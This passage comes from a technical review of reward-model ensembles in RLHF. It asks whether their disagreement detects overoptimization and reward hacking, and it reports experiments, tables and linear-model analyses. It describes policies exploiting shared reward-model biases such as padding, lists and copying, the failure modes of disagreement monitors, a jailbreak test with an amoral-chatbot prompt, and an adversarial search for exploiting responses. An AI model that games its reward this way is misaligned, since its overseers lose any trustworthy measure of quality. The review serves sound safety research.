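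The single models in the 2023 experiments failed in a way that ensembles can fix, because the failures depended on the seed, which makes another member likely to disagree. Under best-of-n, some of the 44-million-parameter models overoptimized and others did not, although only the seed differed. The model with the worst validation loss was among those that did not overoptimize.

The gold model, like Gleave and Irving's oracle, also cannot reveal any bias that the members copy from it. One sample response suggests how much such a model can miss. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model keeps repeating that Seattle-Tacoma is a major hub. The policy trained on the penalized mean avoids the repetition but places the airport about 70 miles east of the city, although it is roughly 14 miles south.

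### Forcing cheap members to differ

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, tried to make the members of an ensemble use fewer resources and differ more from one another. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's pretrained weights W fixed and learns a small correction BA, where A has only a few rows. The five members shared W, but each had its own A and B. When only their random starting weights differed, the members were too similar for their disagreement to be useful.

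Zhai and colleagues therefore rewarded diversity during training. They stacked the members' A matrices into one tall matrix and encouraged a high ratio of its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). The ratio is 1 if all rows point in the same direction and reaches its maximum if they are perpendicular and equally long. Because of the division by the Frobenius norm, scaling up all the weights does not raise the ratio.

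This makes the members' weights differ but does not ensure that their scores differ on responses they score incorrectly. The preference loss applied to the average score, so no single member had to be accurate. The amount of disagreement also depends on how strongly the researchers reward diversity.

In a summarization task with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and a 6-billion-parameter gold model, Zhai and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the ensemble members' standard deviation from their mean score. The policy clearly overoptimized when trained on the plain mean of the diverse ensemble, and the penalty eliminated this over four seeds. Here too, general caution could explain the improvement. They suggest that the penalty may keep the policy from exploring unfamiliar responses, whether good or bad, and list excessive caution towards good responses as a limitation.

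Zhai and colleagues plotted disagreement against the KL divergence from the starting policy, not against gold error. Disagreement among ordinary LoRA members rose quickly up to a divergence of about 50, which made it hard to tell good responses from those of overoptimized policies at 50 to 100. Disagreement among the diverse members rose gradually throughout, which Zhai and colleagues call better out-of-distribution detection. The plot shows that disagreement rose with distance from the starting policy, but they could have calculated that distance without an ensemble.

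Their calibration results do not fill the gap, because they concern predicted preferences and not the spread among ensemble members. The results are also hard to interpret. The reported calibration errors are between 0.48 and 0.52 for reward models that are right about 70% of the time, but under the usual definition, a model with that accuracy that always assigned 50% confidence would have an error of only 0.2.

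### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have mostly tested whether ensembles improve results, not whether disagreement finds errors. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (Lochab and Zhang, 2025) applied the three objectives to a fixed benchmark of helpful and harmless responses. The single reward model averaged 42.7%, the plain mean 41.9%, the penalized mean 41.6% and the minimum 41.1%. On the pairwise parts, where guessing gives 50%, the single model scored 52.1% and 48.6%, so it had learned little for an ensemble to improve. The responses also did not come from a policy optimized against the ensembles.

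Coste and colleagues asked whether ensembles would still help if developers kept retraining the reward models on new responses. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated such retraining with a gold model. Overoptimization shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and never eliminated the problem. Repeated retraining may therefore leave less overoptimization for an ensemble to correct.

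Mathematics problems with known answers can be scored without a simulated true reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average judgement of four language models from different families, one of which was the model being trained. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose at first and then fell while the average judgement kept rising. The experiment had no penalty for disagreement, so it shows only that averaging across model families did not prevent this decline.

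*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* compared the plain and penalized means on GSM8K, using five evaluators to pick the best of 32 responses from a 360-million-parameter model. Of 120 test problems, 44 had at least one correct response among the 32. The plain mean selected a correct response for 12 problems and the penalized mean for 13. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.7 to +4.2 percentage points, so it doesn't rule out a gain as large as those Coste and colleagues found in best-of-n.

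## Disagreement as a policy drifts during training

Coste and colleagues plotted rising variance using simulated labels and reward models that all started from the same pretrained model. Two other studies used human preferences and tracked whether reward models disagree more as a policy changes. One of them also compared reward models from separate pretraining runs, which Gleave and Irving did not do when they explained their weak results.

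### Two reward models trained on separate data

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split Anthropic's dialogue comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They tuned a policy against one, the train model, and scored its responses with both. The other, the test model, had no influence on the tuning. Because each reward model's scores have an arbitrary offset, they subtracted each model's average score on several thousand held-out samples.

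The train and test reward models' average scores stayed close up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the train model scored the policy's responses higher than the test model did. Bai and colleagues tested policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the scores eventually diverged for all of them. Larger reward models were more robust, while policies trained against small ones ended up with poor scores from the 52-billion-parameter test model.

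The gap between the two scores estimates how much tuning has inflated the error specific to the train model. It does not measure error that both models share, so their close agreement early in training does not prove that the responses were getting better. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive for this reason. Eisenstein and colleagues add that both reward models were built on the same pretraining data, so the gap may understate the problem.

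When crowdworkers compared snapshots from a training run, the policy had improved less than the reward model's scores predicted. Much of the difference arose because the policy added only a single response to each conversation during training, after other models had written the rest, whereas crowdworkers held whole conversations with it. A second reward model that scores only responses to the training prompts cannot detect this kind of drift.

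### Five pretraining runs with five finetuning seeds each

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Runs of the same size differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of web text. They finetuned each of the 15 models five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. Two of the tasks used preference pairs, one with the TL;DR summaries that Gleave and Irving had also used and the other with Bai and colleagues' dialogue comparisons.

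Accuracy on held-out pairs barely varied within a group of 25 models. At 3 billion parameters, it was 71.4% for summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% for dialogue (0.6 points). Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the models agree on familiar data and disagree elsewhere. But similar accuracy doesn't establish agreement, because two models that are each right on 71.4% of pairs could differ on as many as 57% of them.

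In the best-of-2 results, 3-billion-parameter reward models from different pretraining runs picked the same one of two summaries 78% of the time, and those from the same run did so 86% of the time. The summaries came from the policy before any tuning, so the reward models already disagreed a good deal before the policy began to drift.

### What other models thought of the best of n

In the best-of-n test, each reward model selected the response it scored highest among n responses, and the other models scored that response. The table gives the average scores at the largest n, which was 64 for summaries and 32 for dialogue. At n = 1 there is only one response to select, and the three averages are equal, at between 0.6 and 0.8.

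| Task | Parameters | Model that picked | Same pretraining run | Different run | Part of the gap due to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 | 73% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 | 71% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 53% |
| Dialogue | 220 million | 2.27 | 2.14 | 1.91 | 64% |
| Dialogue | 770 million | 2.29 | 2.13 | 1.96 | 52% |
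| Dialogue | 3 billion | 2.29 | 2.10 | 1.96 | 41% |

The last column follows from splitting a model's individual error into two parts, p from its pretraining run and f from its finetuning seed. Picking the response with the highest score favours responses on which both parts are positive. Models from the same pretraining run share p but differ in f, so the first drop in each row estimates how much picking inflated f. The second drop, from models of the same run to models of a different run, estimates how much it inflated p. For the largest summarization models, the two estimates are 0.25 and 0.28 points.

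Neither drop reflects an error that all 25 models share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that no statistic computed from the ensemble members' scores alone can reveal such an error, because adding some amount to a response's true reward and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged.

Pretraining accounted for more than half of the gap in five of the six rows, which supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion about shared starting models. But its share shrank with each increase in model size, and for the largest dialogue models the finetuning seed mattered more. Larger models from the same pretraining run also made identical picks less often. When choosing among 64 summaries, two 220-million-parameter models agreed 59% of the time, and two 3-billion-parameter models agreed 43% of the time. For models from different pretraining runs, the figures were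 30% and 26%. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, but they give some reason to doubt that finetune ensembles of much larger models are as uniform as those of small models.

The gap also widened as n grew. For the largest summarization models, it was 0.15 points at n = 2 and 0.53 at n = 64. Noise in the two models' scores could explain this widening without any increase in disagreement on unusual responses. At every n, the gap was about 24% of the picking model's gain in score since n = 1, so the other model's score rose about 76% as much. If two noisy measurements of the same thing are jointly normal with equal variances, selecting on one raises the other by a fixed fraction of the first's gain, equal to the correlation between them. The 78% agreement at n = 2 implies a correlation of 0.77 under the same assumptions, so one could have predicted the gap at n = 64 from ordinary pairs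 of summaries.

In the other five rows, the gap's share of the gain rose by 2 to 3 percentage points between n = 2 and the largest n, so the reward models may disagree slightly more on the top picks. The test covered only small drift from the starting policy, though, because the best of 64 has a KL divergence of at most 3.2 nats from it.

### Falling agreement during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues tuned a summarization policy for 20,000 steps at several strengths of the KL penalty. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries for each validation prompt and computed the rank correlation between the scores of each pair of reward models. The average correlation fell during training, most when the penalty was weak. It was substantially lower between reward models from different pretraining runs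 than between models that shared one. The paper plots these results without giving numerical values.

One weakness of the curves as evidence that unfamiliar responses cause disagreement is that the compared pairs include the reward model used to train the policy. Training inflates that model's scores in particular, so its ranking can drift away from the others even if they still agree with one another as well as before. The size of this effect depends on how many models are in each average. With five models, the one used for training is in 4 of 10 pairs, and a fall in its correlation with the others from 0.8 to zero would lower the average correlation by 0.32. With all 25 models, it is in only 8% of pairs, and the same fall would lower the average by 0.06. Leaving that model out would have shown whether the others also came to disagree with one another.

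The other weakness is that rank correlation depends on how much the summaries differ in quality. If c is the variance of the part of their scores that two reward models share, and v is the variance of each model's individual errors, their correlation is c / (c + v), which is 0.75 when c = 3 and v = 1. If tuning makes the policy's five summaries more alike, so that c falls to 1, the correlation drops to 0.5 even though the models' errors are no larger. Bai and colleagues note that reinforcement learning tends to reduce the variety of a policy's responses.

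Coste and colleagues' variance plot has neither problem. It shows the spread directly, and all five members counted equally in training. If the members' errors were normally distributed and had the same typical size on every response, optimizing their mean would leave the spread unchanged. The spread rose, so the policy must have moved towards responses on which the members differed more. Together, the experiments are good evidence that average disagreement rises as a policy drifts.

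### From the average to a single response

A rise in average disagreement is useful for monitoring a whole training run. Suppose disagreement averages 0.5 on responses from the starting policy and 0.8 on responses from the tuned one, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.3 in both cases. With 1,000 responses from each policy, the difference between the averages is about 22 times its standard error, so it is easy to detect. Single responses are much harder to classify. A threshold that 5% of the starting policy's responses exceed would flag only about 26% of the tuned policy's.

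Those 26% are not necessarily the bad ones. In the best-of-n test, the scores given by reward models from other pretraining runs rose along with the gap, from 0.67 to 2.35 for the largest summarization models. An alarm based on the gap would therefore have flagged responses that were improving by the standards of reward models not used to select them.

Under reinforcement learning, disagreement sometimes rose while quality fell. Eisenstein and colleagues measured quality with a larger T5 reward model. When they trained a summarization policy against a single 220-million-parameter reward model, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the average quality score from −0.46 to −1.78. But a weak penalty lets the policy drift, which can raise disagreement on good and bad responses alike. Testing whether disagreement identifies the bad ones requires comparing responses from the same policy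 at the same stage of training. They report no such comparison.

The drift experiments support disagreement as an effective way to detect out-of-distribution responses only for large groups of responses. Later work has sometimes treated the early results as conclusive. For example, *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), which uses the standard deviation across ensemble members to search for unusual responses, cites 2023 work as showing that disagreement detects out-of-distribution responses effectively.

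### The gain from separate pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues also built ensembles of five reward models and used them to choose responses in best-of-n sampling, with n = 64 for summaries and 32 for dialogue. The win rates below are how often the larger T5 model scored the chosen response above one from the starting policy. The penalized versions subtract one standard deviation of the ensemble's scores from their mean.

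| Task | Parameters | Single model | Finetune ensemble, mean | Finetune ensemble, penalized | Pretrain ensemble, mean | Pretrain ensemble, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 70.3% | 72.1% | 73.1% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 81.6% | 85.0% | 84.7% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 89.5% |
| Dialogue | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 73.5% | 75.2% | 74.8% |
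| Dialogue | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 77.2% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| Dialogue | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 78.8% | 81.6% | 79.7% |

For summaries at 3 billion parameters, averaging reward models from five finetuning seeds raised the win rate by 2 points, and using five pretraining runs instead added another 2.7. For dialogue at the same size, the gains were 2.6 and 1.1 points, which fits the finetuning seed's greater influence on that task. When a prompted language model that had not seen the preference data judged the responses, pretrain ensembles also did better on summaries, but the different kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on dialogue.

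Very little of this gain came from using disagreement as a signal. More varied members help because their errors cancel better in the mean. The disagreement penalty lowered the win rate in nine of the twelve comparisons, including by almost 2 points for both dialogue ensembles at the largest size. The exceptions are mostly among the smallest summarization models, which Eisenstein and colleagues think may suffer more from high variance.

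Separate pretraining had its largest effect in reinforcement learning with small reward models. In dialogue, with 220-million-parameter members and a KL penalty of 0.025, policies tuned against a single model had an average score of −0.35 from the larger T5 model, compared with 0.04 for policies tuned against the mean of a finetune ensemble and 1.22 for the mean of a pretrain ensemble. Penalizing disagreement within the pretrain ensemble lowered the policies' score to 0.64. For summaries, with 3-billion-parameter members and a KL penalty of 0.01, the two kinds of ensemble scored almost the same when the policy optimized the mean (2.36 and 2.37), compared with 1.73 for a single model. The pretrain ensemble led by about 0.2 when the policy optimized the median or the mean with a disagreement penalty. These scores compare policies at the same KL penalty, not at the same distance from the starting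 policy. Even the pretrain ensembles left exploits that all their members rewarded.

### Newer evidence from larger models

Few studies have measured disagreement among large reward models over a training run, and the overhead of running an ensemble is a likely reason. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calls this overhead prohibitive for large language models that score responses while a policy is training.

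*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models trained from Llama and Gemma, two families of pretrained models, with identical preference data and hyperparameters. The reward models kept different value biases, which the paper traces to the pretrained models, and these biases persisted across different sources and amounts of preference data. If all members of an ensemble start from Llama, this kind of bias is part of their shared error. Llama and Gemma differ in far more than a random seed, so the result does not show how much a second pretraining run of the same model would help.

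Mixing model families does not make the errors independent either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* measures the effective size of an ensemble as K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ), where K is the number of members and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Four evaluators, drawn from a pool of five models in three families, were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. The true effective size may be larger, because the audit used a separate learned model as ground truth, and independent noise in that model looks the same as an error shared by all the evaluators.

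The recent experiments closest to that of Bai and colleagues replace reward models with language models that judge responses against a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the policy every 20 training steps with the judge that provides the reward and with a stronger judge from another model family. It treats a widening gap between their scores as the sign of reward hacking, on the grounds that a constant bias in either judge cannot produce or hide a change in that gap. That is true, but the gap can still miss an error that both judges make and the policy learns to exploit.

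*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tracked this kind of gap in policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini served as a weak training judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one, and both were checked against a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 steps, the study took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and computed the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge and the 7-billion-parameter policy, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The rise was nearly the same for the two larger policies, which were tested on the medical questions. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

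Part of the increase may come from how Mahmoud and colleagues define the measure. Once a policy stops making real progress, it earns few new marks, so the judge's ordinary mistakes make up a larger share of the new marks the judge gives. But quality also declined. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

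The panel was also much more accurate than the weak judge, so when they disagreed, the weak judge was probably wrong. The members of an ordinary reward-model ensemble are about equally accurate, so a wide spread in their scores does not show whether the high or the low scores are wrong. Close agreement also had limits in these experiments. Judges using the rubric preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained policy, but judges assessing overall quality without the rubric preferred the untrained policy.

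## Exploits that every member of the ensemble rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies tuned against their pretrain ensembles still developed strange habits. They identified five features that strongly distinguish these policies' responses from both the starting policy's responses and the preference data. They describe these features as reward hacks that ensembling does not prevent, because every member rewards them. The evidence for the habits is good, but the evidence that every member rewards them is weaker.

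### Five habits

For each task, they tuned one policy against the mean of a pretrain ensemble and others against its five members individually. Each member had 770 million parameters. Throughout training, they tracked simple statistics of each policy's responses, such as average length.

| Task | Habit | Preference data | Tuned policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Answers formatted as lists | About 8% of preferred and of rejected responses | About 50% for the ensemble and for three of its members |
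| Reddit summaries | Longer summaries | Preferred summaries slightly longer | Twice as long for the ensemble, much longer for the members |
| Reddit summaries | More text copied from the post | Slight preference for copying | Longest match with the post twice as long for the ensemble |
| News summaries | Shorter summaries | None | Rapid fall for all members |
| News summaries | Fewer numbers | None | Rapid fall for all members |

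The news task has no preference pairs. Its reward models are classifiers that predict whether a text supports a statement, and the policy earned reward for summaries that the article supports.

Some of these habits may be by-products of others. Eisenstein and colleagues describe their measure of copying as the longest common subsequence in one place and the longest common substring in another. The characters of a subsequence can be scattered through the post, so a summary twice as long will share a longer subsequence with it even if it copies no more. A substring must be unbroken, so a doubling in its length would be a clearer sign of copying. Shorter news summaries may also contain fewer numbers because they have less room for them.

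The reward models may not have made any error on the news summaries. One article in the dataset is about a former footballer and his brothers, accused of charity fraud. "A man has appeared in court" would be a factual summary of it but nearly useless. A classifier that gives this summary a high score for factuality is right, and the problem is rewarding only factuality. An ensemble of perfect classifiers would agree on the score. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that every model finds simple strategies of this kind, which would explain why ensembles helped little on this task and why it hardly mattered whether their members shared a pretraining run.

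### How far the members agreed

If a policy trained against one member writes longer and longer summaries, that member presumably rewards length or something that comes with it. If this happens with all five members, they all reward it. The policy and the training algorithm are unlikely to be the cause, because the policies in both summarization tasks started from the same pretrained T5 model, and summaries grew longer in one task and shorter in the other.

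But members can share a preference without giving similar scores. One member could add one point for a long summary and another could add four, and a policy trained on either would learn to write long summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues do not report how much the ensemble disagreed on responses with these habits, or what share of them a disagreement threshold would flag. The ensemble policies in these comparisons were also trained to maximize the plain mean of the members' scores, so they were not penalized for responses on which the members disagreed.

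Lists may well have caused disagreement, since they became common for only three of the five members. Suppose m of K members add b points for a list, and the others add nothing. If the members agree about everything else, their disagreement is

s = b √( m(K − m) / (K(K − 1)) ),

which is 0.55b for three members out of five. The mean rises by 0.6b, so subtracting one standard deviation would cancel about 90% of the reward for writing a list. Such a penalty did not raise overall quality in practice. At the KL weight of the list experiment, the policy tuned against the penalized mean had an average score of 2.03 from the larger T5 model that served as the evaluator, compared with 2.10 for the plain mean. Eisenstein and colleagues do not report how many lists the penalized policy wrote.

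The evaluator's scores also don't show that the habits did harm. The policy whose Reddit summaries doubled in length had a KL weight of 0.01 and scored 2.04. Policies with weights of 0.03 and 0.1, which kept them closer to the starting policy, scored 1.85 and 0.86. By this gold reward, the long summaries were not exploits. But the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members and may overrate length as they do. The prompted language model's judgments did reveal more reward hacking, but they covered only policies tuned against 3-billion-parameter reward models. The main reason to call lists and long summaries errors is therefore that they bear little resemblance to the preference data.

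Eisenstein and colleagues report the members' scores for only one such failure, the wordy dialogue reply that did not answer the user. These are Z-scores, which count standard deviations above or below a model's average, and all of them are positive. They blame a lack of diversity among the reward models. Because they chose the example as an illustration, it shows that such failures happen but not how common they are.

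### Agreeing on the wrong slope

A linear model shows how reward models can agree about responses that are far from their training data. Let φ be a vector of a response's features, such as its length and the number of list items, and let the score from member k be the weighted sum w_k · φ. If Σ is the sample covariance matrix of the members' weights, their disagreement satisfies

s² = φᵀ Σ φ.

With one feature, s is the size of the feature times the standard deviation of its weight across members.

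Suppose that longer responses in the training pairs tended to be better because they contained more information, and that a policy now pads its responses. One unit of length is the typical difference in length between the two responses in a training pair. The five members of an ensemble assign length weights of 0.30, 0.31, 0.29, 0.30 and 0.30 per unit. One unit of padding adds 0.3 points to the mean reward, with a standard deviation of 0.007 across members. Ten units add 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

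The disagreement from padding has risen tenfold, but it is still small compared with how much reward models disagree about ordinary responses. If their usual standard deviation is 0.3, an independent contribution of 0.07 raises it only to 0.31, which no sensible threshold would flag. A plot of the disagreement from padding against length would therefore wrongly suggest successful detection. Padding must reach a length of about 42, where it adds almost 13 points, before it contributes as much disagreement as everything else.

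A penalty on disagreement hardly helps. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers the reward per unit of length from 0.300 to 0.293. Because variance grows with the square of length, subtracting half the variance can make further padding lower the penalized reward, but only beyond a length of 6,000. The KL penalty or a limit on response length would stop the policy much sooner. In the experiments with Reddit summaries, the limit was 128 tokens.

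Weights this close are realistic when the data contain many examples of a feature. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to a single feature is a logistic regression. After N pairs, the standard error of the weight is about 2/√N if the feature's differences have a standard deviation of 1 and most predictions are near 50%. For the roughly 93,000 comparisons that Gleave and Irving trained on, this comes to 0.007, the same as the spread in the example. Even members trained on entirely separate datasets of that size would differ no more than this, and members trained on the same pairs would converge on the same weight. More data of the same kind would bring the members closer together without correcting the slope.

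Disagreement is more useful when the training pairs leave it unclear which feature people care about. Suppose long responses in the data were almost always informative, in the same proportion. The data then determine the sum of the two weights but not how to divide it, and the members may divide it differently:

| Member | Weight of length | Weight of information | Ordinary response (length 1, information 1) | Padded response (length 10, information 1) |
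|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

The members agree perfectly on the ordinary response, and their standard deviation on the padded one is 1.4. A threshold on the standard deviation would easily catch the padded response, but a penalty of one standard deviation would still leave it with a score of 1.9, more than three times the ordinary response's score.

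All five members reward length in this example too, so five policies trained separately would all learn to pad. The curves for the Reddit summaries are compatible with either example, even though disagreement detects the exploit only in the second. Pretraining may determine which example is closer to the truth. If length is easier to extract from a pretrained model's representations than information is, every member may put most of the weight on length, and repeating the pretraining with a new random seed might not change that.

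One can tell the two cases apart by measuring the weights directly. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite a response so that it gains one attribute and otherwise changes as little as possible. The average change in score is the reward model's bias towards that attribute. If one measured this bias for every ensemble member, the mean would estimate the shared bias and the standard deviation would estimate the part that disagreement can reveal.

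### Ensembles far from the training data

Eisenstein and colleagues explain the shared exploits by claiming that ensembles in general estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data. They cite *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation Using Deep Ensembles* by Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2017). In that paper's main results, however, ensembles showed higher uncertainty on out-of-distribution examples, such as images of letters shown to networks trained to classify digits. Uncertainty can rise and still be too low, so the claim may be correct, but the 2017 paper is weak support for it.

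Whether the claim holds for reward models depends on what one measures. A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs for which two classes are equally probable. The equivalent for preferences is the set of response pairs with equal scores. The table uses the first example again, with weights close to 0.30, to compare two responses that differ only in length.

| Gap in length | Average probability that the longer one wins | Standard deviation of the probability | Standard deviation of the score gap |
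|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 0.17 points | 0.007 |
| 10 | 95% | 0.32 points | 0.07 |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.03 points | 0.14 |

Far from the boundary, the spread in probabilities shrinks nearly to zero while the spread in scores keeps growing. Disagreement measured in probabilities, as in Gleave and Irving's ensemble, can therefore be lower on an extreme exploit than on a mild one.

Even for scores, disagreement depends more on an input's direction from the training data than on its distance. In the linear regression from *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, members agree about any input that varies only along directions present in the training data, however extreme it is. A very long summary is extreme in a familiar direction. This fits the second half of Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation, that policies move to regions where all reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same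 way. A detector that measures distance from the training responses could still flag such a summary.

### Biases across developers

The members of a research ensemble usually share an architecture, training data and training method. Reward models from different developers have less in common, but they still share some biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models, including the best available. Problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) persisted despite earlier work on them. The study also found new biases related to answer order and to the styles of particular language models. A simple linear correction inside the reward model reduced the biases that came from spurious correlations but was less effective on others. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time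 Intervention* (2026) also describes high scores for long responses, regardless of helpfulness, as a common fault.

Annotators' common leanings are a likely source of some of these biases, since even datasets collected independently will contain them.

The audit by Wang and colleagues is sometimes relevant here, but it covers only one reward model in detail, Skywork-V2-8B, which is built on Llama 3.1 and led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. Their method searches for attributes that the reward model favours and a stronger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, disfavours. Of 17 candidates tested on new prompts, 10 were statistically significant for both models. They found that the reward model preferred triple spaces between words in some kinds of conversation. On questions about made-up events, adding false details raised the reward model's score by 2.5 points on average, although Claude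 preferred the version with those details only 16% of the time.

Skywork-V2-8B also strongly favoured lists when users asked how to do everyday tasks, but not on a broad mixture of prompts. The much older T5 reward models apparently favoured lists too, even though they came from a different developer and a different pretrained model. This similarity is weak evidence of a shared bias, especially because lists are a good format for instructions.

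Wang and colleagues caution that a policy may never learn to exploit some of the biases they found, because they involve responses so unlike what it normally writes. For example, none of the responses they sampled had triple spaces. Long answers and lists are ordinary, so a policy will produce them early in training and be rewarded for them. The biases most likely to matter are therefore those that ordinary text can trigger, and reward models have plenty of data to learn the same weight for these.

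### A test of ten reward models

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful comparison across developers. It altered response pairs from RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, then tested ten leading reward models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, eight of them built on Llama.

One test added the comment "# bad" to every line of correct Python code and "# good" to every line of incorrect code. Comments don't change what code does. The ten models had picked the correct code in 70 to 99% of the original pairs. With the comments added, eight picked it in less than half of the pairs, and one of those picked it in only 10%.

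These accuracies limit how different two models' errors can be, although they do not show which pairs each model got wrong. If one model is right on a fraction a of the pairs and another on a fraction b, both are wrong on at least 1 − a − b of them. The table applies this bound to GRM, the 3-billion-parameter model with 10% accuracy, which is built on Llama 3.2. Each of the other models comes from a different developer.

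| Compared with GRM | Built on | Accuracy | Both wrong | One right, one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM, 8 billion | Llama | 15% | 75–85% | 5–25% |
| Skywork-Reward, 27 billion | Gemma | 39% | 51–61% | 29–49% |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | InternLM | 56% | 34–44% | 46–66% |
| Self-taught evaluator, 70 billion | Llama | 63% | 27–37% | 53–73% |

GRM and URM must have made the same mistake on at least three quarters of the pairs, even though different developers built them. The overlap with the Gemma model is smaller but still at least half, so a different base model does not ensure different errors. It isn't necessary for them either, since the smallest overlap is with another Llama model, which is much larger and names the better of two responses instead of scoring each one.

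The ten models shared other errors far less. One test placed a harmful request inside a jailbreak, a prompt that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot, and checked whether reward models still preferred a refusal. InternLM2 preferred the refusal in 32% of cases and the Self-taught evaluator in 8%, while the other eight ranged from 58 to 96%. The two models that did best on the misleading comments were the only ones to fail on most of these pairs. An ensemble that included them would disagree a lot on both tests.

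A third test suggests that reward models from the same developer share some errors. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, correct solutions always put the final answer in a box, and incorrect ones put it after a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, the four Skywork models lost 15 to 23 percentage points of accuracy, although one was built on Gemma and three on Llama. None of the other six models lost more than 13 points, and one gained a point. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) attributes such failures to reward models relying on formatting cues and harmless artifacts in their training data.

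All of these inputs were written by hand or produced by fixed rules, not optimized against any of the models. Wu and colleagues expect that transformations learned for a particular model would do more damage. Such exploits might work less well on other reward models, in which case disagreement would detect them more reliably.

### What a mixed ensemble could catch

Different training data can remove a bias completely. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) includes a reward model that prefers responses containing the word "AI". When GPT-4.1-mini wrote responses to 1,000 prompts with and without the word, the reward model scored the version with it higher 76.9% of the time. Four reward models from outside the study more often preferred the version without it. A policy tuned by direct preference optimization had nearly the same bias as the study's reward model, at 74.4%. This suggests that the bias came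 from the preference data and that training more ensemble members on those data would not have exposed it.

Using different pretrained models helps with other errors. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* traced different value biases to the Llama and Gemma families, so combining reward models from both would keep each family's biases from being shared by the whole ensemble. Much of the error may still be shared. For the mixed evaluators in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, shared error made up a little over half of the error variance, assuming the evaluators' errors had equal variances.

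To detect an exploit, an ensemble needs only one member that does not reward it. If four of five members add b points for some feature, the formula used above for lists gives a disagreement of 0.45b, not much less than when three members do. The mean is still too high by 0.8b, so disagreement can flag a response that the ensemble continues to overrate. Subtracting a large multiple of the variance would lower the response's score, but it can lower it too much. Hahami and colleagues describe an ensemble of ten in which two members give a suspect response a low reward. A heavy variance penalty puts the response's score below the lowest member's reward, and no weighted average of the members' rewards could be that low.

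Combining reward models from different developers causes more false alarms. Models with different data and pretraining also disagree more about good responses, and their scores may be on different scales. The threshold for flagging a response therefore has to be higher, so a single dissenting member may not be enough to reach it.

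## Searching for responses on which reward models disagree

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Alexander Bukharin and colleagues searched for responses that exploit a particular reward model, whereas the alterations Wu and colleagues tested were not aimed at any one model. They trained a policy to write responses that the targeted model scores above average and a second model scores low. Its responses were nearly always bad, and they tended to be worse the more the two models disagreed about them. On ordinary responses, disagreement had almost no relation to quality.

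### How the search works

The reward model under attack is the target. Bukharin and colleagues normalized each model's scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If R₁ is the target's score for a response and R₂ the second model's, the searching policy receives

R₁ − κR₂ if R₁ is above T, and a far lower reward otherwise.

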